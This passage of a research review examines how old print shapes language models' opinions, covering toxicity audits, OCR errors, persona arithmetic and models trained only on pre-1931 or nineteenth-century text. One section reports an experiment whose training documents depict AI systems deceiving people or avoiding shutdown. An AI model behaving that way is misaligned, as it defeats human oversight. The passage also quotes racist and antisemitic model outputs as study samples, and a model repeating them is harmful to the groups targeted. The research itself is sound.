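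| 2 | Clearly states a prejudice, but without aggression or any attempt to spread it |
| 3 | Promotes hatred, exclusion or the superiority of a group, or calls for violence |

Few passages scored above 0 for any kind of prejudice, and between 0% and 3% of passages in each collection scored 3. American newspapers, American books, French books and the Italian collection had the highest scores overall, and religious prejudice was most common in books. These rates are low but not negligible, because 1% of the old print in Common Corpus would be nearly 9 billion tokens.

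The thresholds can also let prejudice through. Arnett and colleagues add up a passage's five scores (four for prejudice and one for violence) and treat it as free of toxicity if the total is 3 or less and no single score is above 2. An 1890 essay that calmly argued that women were unfit to vote would probably get a 2 for gender and nothing else, so it would pass. The audit also can't show whose writing is missing, since a corpus with no women authors could score 0 throughout.

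The rates depend on which model grades the passages. In trials, Claude 3 Haiku often gave a 3 where human readers did not, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Arnett and colleagues chose Llama because it agreed best with people on the 15 hand-labelled passages. In their published training data, about 12% of passages score above 0 for religious prejudice and 36% for violence. These shares are inflated because they removed most of the harmless passages to give Celadon enough harmful examples to learn from.

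### How software misreads old text

OCR errors affect embeddings because a misread word gets its own vector. Borenstein and colleagues listed 110 common misreadings in their newspapers and compared splitting the text into whole words with splitting it into word fragments. The correct spelling was among the misreading's five nearest neighbours 64% of the time with whole words and 37% with fragments. But fragments gave more consistent results over repeated runs on the same newspapers. The overlap between a word's 20 nearest neighbours in different runs was 0.66 for fragments and 0.59 for whole words, where 1 would mean identical lists. The researchers chose whole words, and their overall results varied little between runs.

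More text reduces the effect of OCR errors on word embeddings. *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English* (Hosseini, Beelen and colleagues, 2021) describes embeddings trained on about 48,000 British Library books and cites earlier tests in which large scanned collections gave robust vectors despite OCR errors. These errors are therefore a bigger problem for a few thousand colonial newspapers than for Google Books. A large collection can still be unrepresentative, though, and the paper notes that the criteria for choosing the British Library books are unclear.

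Software trained on modern text also makes mistakes unrelated to scanning. Borenstein and colleagues found that many of the "women" the software identified in their newspapers were ships, which writers called "she". In a sample of 56 people, the software got race and gender right about 80% of the time.

In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) had a language model rewrite 200 modern texts, labelled by emotion, in the style of earlier periods. A classifier that was right about 82% of the time on modern texts did worse the older the style became, and genuine old prose is probably harder to classify than these imitations.

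They also asked GPT-5.5 to label the emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books, and compared its labels with their own. Its accuracy was 94%, but its average F1 score was only 0.69, and its score for irony was 0.60. F1 combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Accuracy can be misleading when a label is rarely needed. If 10 paragraphs in 200 are ironic, a program that never detects irony is still 95% accurate. The same problem affects Celadon, which matched Llama's disability scores 98.5% of the time, mostly because nearly all of them were 0. On a measure that allows for this, it scored only about 70%.

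Johansen and colleagues admit that their own labels could be wrong too, and stronger models have appeared since. Most public domain text is also easier to read than seventeenth-century prose. But irony from any period can mislead a program about a writer's moral opinions. For example, a program that took Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* literally would record that he favoured eating Irish children.

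Historians can correct for a program's errors by labelling a random sample of the corpus. Suppose a program flags 8% of a corpus as sexist. In a random sample of 500 passages, it flags 7% and historians flag 11%. The program's figure is therefore about 4 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 8 + 4 = 12%. This works even with a poor program if the sample is random, although a better program gives a more precise estimate. The 15 hand-labelled passages from Common Corpus are far too few for such a correction, and Arnett and colleagues did not draw them at random from the whole corpus.

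### Comparing different authors from the same years

The main results in these studies come from text with all its authors pooled, so they cannot separate a period effect from a selection effect. One way to do so would be to compare authors from different groups in the same years, writing in the same genres. Suppose that in books from the 1890s, politics scores −0.06 in men's writing and −0.02 in women's, and that men wrote 90% of the text. The combined score would be roughly −0.056. With equal amounts of text by each it would be −0.04. About 0.016 of the male lean would then come from women's scarcity in print, and 0.04 would remain after correcting for it. (These figures are invented, and embeddings trained on mixed text do not average quite so neatly.)

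Underwood and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they studied how men and women novelists described their characters, and their results pointed mainly to a period effect. Beelen and colleagues compared Liberal and Conservative newspapers month by month, but they measured vocabulary, not attitudes. The VICTEUR project also plans to include writing by the migrants, which could be compared with what English novelists wrote about them.

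Much of the available data makes such comparisons difficult. The Google and Japanese datasets contain only yearly word counts, which can't be divided by author. Researchers need the full texts and reliable information about who wrote them. Programs that infer gender from names can distort the result. When Johansen and colleagues tested one on Stockholm tax records from 1920, it missed a third of the women and made the pay gap between men and women look about 13% smaller than it was. A correction based on 326 hand-checked records removed nearly all of the error.

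Embeddings also need a lot of text. Sakai and colleagues found that the quality of their yearly embeddings depended strongly on the amount available, which is a problem for groups that published little. There is probably enough fiction by Victorian women for a good comparison, but much less by labourers or formerly enslaved people, so counting adjectives or close reading may work better for them. Even a successful comparison would cover only people who got into print, so if the middle-class women who published in the 1890s agreed with the men, their housemaids may still have disagreed.

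## Theory and controlled experiments on how training text sets a model's views

A base model learns from many authors who disagreed with each other, and the prompt contains evidence about which kind of author is writing. An attitude that dominates the corpus therefore does not appear in every answer. The same model can argue against women's suffrage after one opening sentence and for it after another.

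### Why prediction produces a mixture of authors

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "Votes for women would be", and 60% of them continue with "a calamity" and 40% with "a blessing". The average penalty is lowest when the model gives the two endings probabilities of 60% and 40%, so training pushes the model to reproduce the disagreement in its corpus.

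The penalty falls further if the model also uses clues from earlier in the document. A page that opens with a bishop's complaint about campaigners is more likely to continue with the calamity, while a report of a suffrage meeting is more likely to continue with the blessing. The model can learn this without author labels, because any internal signal that separates bishops from campaigners improves its predictions.

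*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this on a small scale with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the new articles the network produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote as that type 89% of the time.

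The encyclopedia as a whole had no consistent view, but most of its articles did, and the network learned to keep to one author's beliefs within an article. Andreas also describes an earlier experiment on real text, where a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit predicted the reviewers' ratings with 92% accuracy, and fixing it high or low made the generated reviews positive or negative. Whether a reviewer likes a product is much easier to detect than a writer's class or religion, and Andreas concedes that real models infer a text's author less cleanly than his toy network did.

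Later researchers usually use the word "persona" for the kind of writer a model is imitating. A base model has no fixed persona. If the prompt doesn't indicate who is writing, the model may continue as a clergyman on one attempt and as a campaigner on the next.

### A worked example

Suppose that group A writes 85% of the text on a contested subject and backs a view 70% of the time. Group B writes the other 15% and backs the view 20% of the time. If a prompt gives no clue to the writer, the probability of the view is the average of the two groups' support, weighted by their shares of the text: 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.625. If the groups had written equal amounts, the probability would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45.

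| Prompt | Weight on A | Weight on B | Probability of the view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No clue, corpus as it stands | 85% | 15% | 62.5% |
| No clue, groups write equally | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Names a writer from group A | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Names a writer from group B | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Contains a phrase typical of B | 41% | 59% | 41% |

The last row uses Bayes' rule. If the phrase occurs in 40% of B's texts and 5% of A's, the chance that B is writing is (0.15 × 0.40) / (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.05), or about 59%. In this example, a single phrase changes the answer more than equalising the corpus would.

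If A and B each make up half of the population, and their writers are typical of them, the 17.5-point gap between 62.5% and 45% is a selection effect, and the remaining 45% is a period effect. Reweighting the corpus changes only the answers to prompts that leave some doubt about the writer's group. A prompt that clearly identifies the writer as a member of B yields 20% whether B wrote 15% of the text or half of it.

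In this example, identifying the writer's group lowers the average training penalty by about 10%. The penalty for predicting whether a text backs the view averages 0.95 bits (using base-2 logarithms) if the model ignores the writer and 0.86 bits if it always identifies the group.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The 85% in the example is A's share of the text on the subject, which can differ greatly from A's share of the whole corpus. Victorian women, for instance, had a much larger share of novels than of open argument about women's rights. Many programs that run models always choose the most likely answer instead of drawing at random, which turns 62.5% into 100% and 45% into 0%.

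Naming the writer works less well than the table suggests when other people have often written in that writer's voice. The words "A housemaid writes" appear in comic sketches and novels by people who employed housemaids. Suppose group A wrote nine-tenths of the passages that open this way and real housemaids wrote the rest. If group A's imaginary housemaids back the view 60% of the time and real housemaids back it 20% of the time, a model given this prompt would back it 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 56% of the time. A model also has fewer examples to learn from when a group is small, so its persona for that group may be cruder as well as rarer.

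Persona prompts also have a practical weakness, which is that their effects may not carry over to another model or prompt. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much the odds of an answer change when one attribute of the persona changes, using 57 attributes and seven matched pairs of open models. It concluded that such effects can be "predictable without being portable". A researcher who measures how much naming a Methodist miner shifts one model's answers would have to measure the shift again after changing the model or the prompt.

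The arithmetic also assumes that a model reproduces the proportions in its training text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built eleven training sets, raising the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then tuned three base models on each set and counted how often the models' answers matched each group's.

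On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance. A model trained on 70% Democratic answers, for example, typically sided with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities, so it did not come only from picking the likeliest answer. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers followed the training mix much more closely.

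Given this evidence, the 62.5% in the example could underestimate how often the majority view would appear. But Liu and colleagues tuned existing base models on multiple-choice answers, and a model trained on millions of pages in which opinions come up in passing may not exaggerate the majority view by the same amount.

### An experiment with pretraining from scratch

Pretraining is expensive, so few researchers have trained several models from scratch to compare the effects of different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did so in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI make a model misbehave. That question has little to do with Victorian opinion, but their design is the cleanest test of whether pretraining text sets a model's later choices.

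The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. One model got the text unfiltered. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most material about AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents, and replaced it with other web text. The last two got the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, equal to about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The systems in one model's documents chose badly, for instance by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, while those in the other model's documents chose well.

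Tice and colleagues then asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The added documents covered some of these scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad choices added | 51% | 40% |
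| Documents about good choices added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of new text had a larger effect than removing 9%. The prompt tells the model it is an AI assistant, which may lead it to draw on accounts of AI in the corpus. Ordinary web pages seldom describe an AI system deciding whether to obey a shutdown order, while the added sets contained about 2,800 documents for each covered question. The added documents were probably most of the corpus's text on those decisions, which could explain their larger effect.

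Much the same could hold for old print. Essays in favour of women's suffrage might be a tiny fraction of a corpus but a large fraction of its text on suffrage. However, Tice and colleagues did not test questions on which people disagree, and libraries do not hold thousands of essays by groups such as Victorian housemaids on each question a developer might ask.

The experiment has other limits. It included only one full run of each kind, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller gaps, such as 45% against 51%. The questions offered only two actions, and the models were far smaller than leading commercial ones.

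Adding the documents about good choices late in training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Tice and colleagues also made a version that was trained on these documents only in the last 1% of its base training. After post-training, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, although it had been given only about a tenth as many. Late text therefore seems to have more effect per page. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that starts with a finished model, since the new text always comes last.

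### Political text and political answers

For political opinions, the evidence from whole pretraining corpora is only correlational. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three families of open models and used a language model to record whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. The open models then responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each presented 2,160 times in varied wordings.

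Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. Across the eight policies, the leanings of the data and of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Each correlation rests on only eight points, however, and the pretraining corpora correlated with one another even more closely, at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the models' answers.

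Nearly all experiments that change the training data start with a pretrained model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six sets of text. Three sets came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news outlets, and three from Reddit forums sorted similarly. They then scored the models on the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to place a respondent on economic and social scales from −10 to 10.

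Left-wing text generally moved the models to the left and right-wing text to the right. The largest shift came from left-wing Reddit text, which took RoBERTa from 2.97 on the social scale, a conservative score, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and news text by 0.64. Training for longer on more text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suspect that the original pretraining is hard to undo.

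Feng and colleagues had removed hateful posts beforehand, so ordinary partisan writing, the kind that toxicity filters tend to leave in old print, was enough to cause these shifts. They also split the sources into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than models trained on earlier text from the same kind of source, so the period mattered as well as the writers' politics.

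One remark in their paper bears directly on books, but it is weak evidence. They found the BERT family of models, which includes RoBERTa, more socially conservative than the GPT family. They suggested this might be because BERT models learned partly from BookCorpus, a collection of books, while later models learned mostly from the more liberal web. BookCorpus consists largely of self-published novels from the internet era, so the comparison is not evidence about Victorian print. The two families also differ in design and in how the researchers had to question them.

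Critics of the political compass test say its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear. A more recent experiment, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used plainer questions. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, on news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. After as few as 6,400 documents, when asked in Chinese about China's politics, the retrained model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

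*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, describes a case in which the original model answered that China was an autocracy and the new version called it a democracy. The team also warns that recently added documents are likely to influence a model more than older ones. The experiment shows that state-coordinated text can change a model's answers, but not how much of a commercial model's behaviour it explains. Such text made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one large web corpus, though the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions.

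State media is an extreme case of selection, since officials decide which opinions are printed. The laws of slaveholding South Carolina similarly limited which opinions were printed, and a model cannot infer from the surviving text that other people disagreed but could not publish.

### Tuning modern models on text from other periods

Three projects have tried to give a modern model the outlook of an earlier time. The most ambitious, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and divided it by century. Qiu and colleagues continued pretraining two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on each of the nine centuries. They then trained the 18 resulting models to follow instructions, using modern examples chosen to be free of moral preferences, and measured the models' values on 19 scales with 5,104 questions.

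Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflected historical changes in values only to a limited extent. One possible reason is that the collection contains only around 10 billion tokens, while Llama 3 had already learned from some 15 trillion, mostly modern. But Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers with a few thousand documents, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. Their documents dealt directly with the subjects of their questions, whereas more than two-thirds of the ProgressGym text is legal. A model would learn little about loyalty or fairness in general from a court report about a disputed boundary. The modern instruction examples may also have shifted the models back towards modern values.

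Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, used shorter periods and a narrower kind of text. Their BookPAGE corpus contains 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, nearly all too recent to be in the public domain. They tuned three modern models separately on each decade's books and had them complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times each. GPT-4 then sorted the answers by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation.

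| Llama 3 tuned on novels from | Woman as chief executive | Same-sex partner for a woman | Black mathematician | Muslim defacing a monument |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950s | 8% | 2% | 28% | 22% |
| 1980s | 4% | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| 2000s | 12% | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 22% | 12% | 6% | 48% |

Madhusudan and colleagues interpret these figures as a record of changing attitudes, and report similar trends in the other two models. Some of the movement is probably noise. The rise from 8% to 22% for women executives is from 4 of 50 answers to 11, which is close to what chance could produce. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the growing association of Islam with vandalism partly to the attacks of September 2001, but the figure for the 1980s is almost as high as the one for the 2000s.

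A different problem is that a tuned model may mix the attitudes of two periods, and its answers alone don't show which period an attitude came from. In the column for mathematicians, the model tuned on 1950s novels made the mathematician Black in 28% of its answers and white in 20%. American bestsellers of the 1950s probably didn't contain more Black mathematicians than white ones. The result more likely comes from the original modern model, which had already been through post-training before it was tuned on the novels.

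The third project used almost no text. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona as a result, and that the effect was much weaker in open models. The paper's own results indicate that the strength of the effect in small open models depends heavily on the other examples in the training set.

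A list of birds contains no opinions about women or empire, so the tuning cannot have taught the model any. On the mixture account, GPT-4.1 had already learned from its pretraining how nineteenth-century writers sound, and the old names were strong evidence that one of them was writing. This limits what the persona can reveal about the period, because a modern corpus contains historical novels, film scripts and school essays about the Victorians as well as books by them. The persona may draw as much on these later portrayals as on the Victorians' own books.

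ProgressGym, BookPAGE and the bird-name experiment all concern modern models, so none shows what a model would answer if it had never read anything modern. Finding that out requires pretraining a model from scratch on old text.

### How far post-training overrides pretraining

Most people use a model only after post-training, which could in principle replace the views it learned from its corpus. Tice and colleagues tested this by giving their four models the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A gap remained even when they told each model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on unfiltered text made bad choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI.

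After post-training, though, the model trained on extra documents about bad choices behaved better than the unfiltered one, reversing their original order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Their post-training examples also dealt mainly with misuse and toxic language, while the test covered deception and power-seeking, so post-training on those subjects might have closed more of the gap.

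Ceron and colleagues' data cannot show how strong the effect of post-training is, because the post-training favored the same views as the pretraining. In the two post-training sets for the model OLMo 3, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than four to one in one set and six to one in the other. The base model already leaned the same way as the finished versions on the eight policies. Using modern examples to post-train a model built on Victorian books would be a harder test, because the post-training would work against the pretraining.

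Whether later training can reverse a view also depends on the method. Liu and colleagues gave models a strong political preference and then tried to remove it. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, restored an even balance when the new examples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left most of the old preference in place unless the new data clearly favoured the other side. With reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own answers over others, some models never reached an even balance with any mix of data. The original preference came from fine-tuning, so one that comes from pretraining may respond differently.

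Post-training can also change a model's direct answers more than the associations behind them. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave eleven models and about 2,000 people short descriptions of invented individuals and asked, for instance, how likely they would be to hire them. The descriptions varied at random in details such as gender, religion and nationality. People rated Muslims as less socially close to them, while some models rated Muslims higher than people with no religion. Post-trained models showed the strongest tendency to favour disadvantaged groups, but bias against these groups persisted in tests that raised the subject less openly.

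Weeber and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models showed little prejudice when a prompt stated that someone was Black, but a good deal when the person's dialect implied it. The contrast was sharpest in models tuned on human feedback. Asking a model a survey question about whether women should vote could therefore miss attitudes from old books that would still affect a story it wrote about a female doctor.

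Comparisons between base models and post-trained ones are less precise than they appear. Base models often fail to answer a survey question, list several answers or continue the text in some other way, so researchers have to discard many of their replies. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from post-trained models giving usable answers more often.

Post-training mostly adjusts one persona, the helpful assistant. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that tuning a model under one persona affects another more when the two are closer together in the model's internal representations. If that holds for personas learned from old print, teaching the assistant to support women's suffrage might hardly change how the same model answers when asked to write as a bishop in 1890.

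## Tests of models trained only on old text

Pretraining a model only on old text keeps it from learning later portrayals of a period, which a modern model can imitate. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, call this an expensive, brute-force solution, because historians might need a new model for every society they study. Several groups have nevertheless trained such models, and small ones are cheap. Szymon Kocur, an independent researcher in Warsaw, trained three on old Polish text for about $104 of rented computing.

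### The models

The largest of these models is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. They trained it on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computing, so any difference between the two models should come from the text.

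TypewriterLM has a cutoff of 1913 and was trained almost entirely on Harvard's books. Ranke-4B, from researchers in Zurich and Cologne, is a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Mr. Chatterbox* (Venturella, 2026) is a much smaller model, trained on British texts published between 1837 and 1899. Its web page describes it as a Victorian gentleman and warns that it may express the views of the time and state falsehoods with confidence. For the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) collected 294,369 documents, over 90% of them periodical issues.

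| Model | Parameters | Training text | Dates of the text |
|---|---:|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | to 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1700–1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | over 28,000 British texts | 1837–1899 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (three models) | 0.05 to 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1800–1918 |

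All of these models are weak by current standards. Luo and colleagues tested the common sense of several of them by having them pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage, so guessing would score 25%. Talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with an eighth as many parameters. TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and Mr. Chatterbox 28.2%. The test is in modern English, which puts historical models at a disadvantage, but a model that can barely follow an everyday passage may also misread questions on topics such as abortion.

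### From opinion polls to unfinished sentences

The most detailed test of a historical model's moral views is a by-product of an experiment on people. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a conversation with talkie changes how people see the past. The experiment required moral questions that both talkie and a modern model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could answer.

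They took the questions from two sources. One was a pool of about 420 survey questions, including many that the polling company Gallup had first asked between 1935 and 1969. The other was the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. The General Social Survey was too large to read through, so they ranked its questions by how much the answers had changed over the years. They then took the question whose answers had changed most in each subject area, which added another 44.

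Many candidate questions were unsuitable because they were about facts, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, or behaviour, such as whether someone went to church last week. Others depended on later events, such as a 1954 question about that year's Supreme Court ruling on school segregation. The researchers rewrote these to be about the practice itself, in this case teaching children of different races in the same schools, or dropped them if they couldn't. Forty-one questions remained, and the researchers used twelve, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

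They then turned each question into the start of a sentence, called a stem, and left out words such as "wrong" so that the judgement had to come from the model. A 1969 Gallup question about whether sex before marriage was wrong became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". They tried two to five versions of each stem on talkie. One about a woman ending a pregnancy failed because talkie took it to mean childbirth, so they added the word "deliberately".

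To complete a stem, each model first gave a one-word judgement. The researchers then put that word into the sentence, added "The reason is that", and asked for an ending of at most twelve words. When they used "because" instead, talkie tended to repeat its judgement as the reason. They drew 25 samples per item from each model, plus one in which the model always chose the most likely word.

Finally, they picked one completion per item to represent each model. They gave priority to the side that appeared most often in the model's completions, and also wanted one that made sense and that a present-day participant could understand and perhaps guess. They didn't edit the text. The side therefore generally reflects a majority of the 25 samples, but the wording comes from the most usable sample and may not be typical.

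### Ten disagreements out of twelve

The twelve items covered married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and openly gay teachers. Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of them.

Talkie completed the stem on marriage between a man and a woman of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It completed the one on striking or spanking a child who misbehaves with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". Talkie's samples were split between approval and disapproval on both spanking and euthanasia, so the published completion on spanking shows only one of the two positions. This fits the view of a language model as a mixture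 of authors who disagreed.

The figure of ten out of twelve is weak evidence about moral questions in general. Yakura and colleagues warn against using it that way because they chose contested subjects, and their procedure for selecting questions from the General Social Survey favoured those on which opinion had changed most. A set that included theft and perjury would have produced more agreement.

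GPT-5.5 took sides partly because the researchers restricted it to a positive or negative verdict, after 94 of its first 300 samples commented on the question instead of answering it. It also differs from talkie in size and post-training, as well as in the age of its training text. Talkie's modern twin would have been a closer comparison, and Yakura and colleagues recommend using it in a follow-up.

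### Why the polls come too late

After choosing the completions, the researchers compared talkie's side on each of the eight Gallup items with the majority in the oldest available poll. The two matched on five. One of the three mismatches was abortion, where the 1962 poll asked about a specific case but the stem was general. Excluding that item, they matched on five of seven.

This is weak evidence that talkie reflects public opinion, because a model choosing sides by coin toss would match at least five of eight polls 36% of the time, and at least five of seven 23% of the time.

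Even if talkie had matched the polls on all eight questions, that would not have shown that it reflects public opinion in its own period. Its text ends in 1930, Gallup's polls begin in 1935, and some of the eight questions date from the 1950s or 1960s. Most of the Depression and the Second World War fell between the end of its text and those later questions. A mismatch could mean that the people who got into print before 1931 disagreed with the public (a selection effect), or that the public later changed its mind. A match is also ambiguous, because printed and public opinion could have differed in 1930 and converged by the time Gallup asked. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat agreement as evidence about the model's "voice" and not as a test against opinion in its own era.

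The early polls were also skewed. Gallup wanted to predict elections, so its samples in the 1930s included too few women, Black Americans and poor people. A model trained on text by well-off white men might match such a poll better than it would match the views of the whole population.

### What people concluded from talking to talkie

In the experiment, 240 adults in Britain and the United States chatted with talkie or GPT-5.5 and then tried to predict how the model would complete four of the twelve stems. Before and after, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago had valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

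Yakura and colleagues present this as the correction of an illusion, because other research finds that people tend to overrate the morals of the past. They measured it only minutes after the conversation, and participants in the talkie group knew they were dealing with a historical model. Participants also lowered their opinion of everyone who was alive at the time, an inference the model cannot support. Its answers extrapolate from what some people had published, and the questions were chosen partly to bring out disagreement.

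### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Kocur tested for prejudice in two ways. He first gave his two larger models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a heading typical of the period (Galicia was the part of Poland under Austrian rule). Both continued it as a newspaper column. The middle-sized model's column described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model's column imitated a population study and contradicted itself within three lines. It gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews in the province, then a figure of 82,000 for all the Jews who had once lived there. Galicia's actual Jewish population was over 800,000 by 1910.

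A prompt like that makes a hostile answer more likely, so Kocur also tested the models with neutral prompts. He used 2,577 openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group and were not in the models' training data. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three to be prejudiced.

If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but with only three cases the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3%. One person made the judgements, and continuations counted as mentioning a group only if they matched a word list. Five modern language models graded 301 flagged continuations by the same written criterion, and the share they classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%.

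How often the model produces antisemitic text depends more on the prompt than on anything else Kocur varied. Users would seldom see it when asking about train times or the weather but may see it immediately if they raise the subject of Jews, so the model's average rate is a poor guide to what a particular user will see.

The screen can't show how common these views were among Poles. Nearly four-fifths of the text comes from the digital collection of one library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków, and Kocur points out that the corpus inherits the gaps in what that library collected and scanned. He also left out the periodicals of Poland's National Library because he could not download their text when he built the corpus. Galicia's newspapers certainly printed antisemitic articles, but that doesn't establish whether peasants who never read them held the same views. Because the corpus is in Polish,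 it also leaves out what the province's Jews were writing in Yiddish.

### Answering as a particular writer

Victorians disagreed with one another, so few historians want to know what "the Victorians" thought about a subject. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model can answer as a specified kind of writer, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. The test has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. The researchers began with a random selection from Harvard's books and rejected well-known authors, whose work modern models might have memorised. To widen the range of views, they then added more books by women, a formerly enslaved man's life story, and works printed in English in Ireland, India, China and Japan.

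One question is how important Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. The model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and former army physician who published a history of the subject in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced Western education themselves and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic writing from the period, so a model can't identify the right one by style alone.

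The first of the test's two parts measures the probability a model assigns to the genuine answer and to several wrong ones. Talkie's base model did better here than the other six models tested. On questions that call for a passage in a particular voice, it rated the genuine answer most probable 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. The gap shows that old text helps. But each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% to 25% of the time, and talkie did at best somewhat better than chance.

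In the second part, models write their own answers. For the hardest questions, a Claude model from Anthropic compares each answer with genuine and false ones. An average genuine answer scores 90 points on this scale.

| Model | Missing phrases and sentences | Writing in a given voice | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| talkie, tuned for conversation | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
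| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
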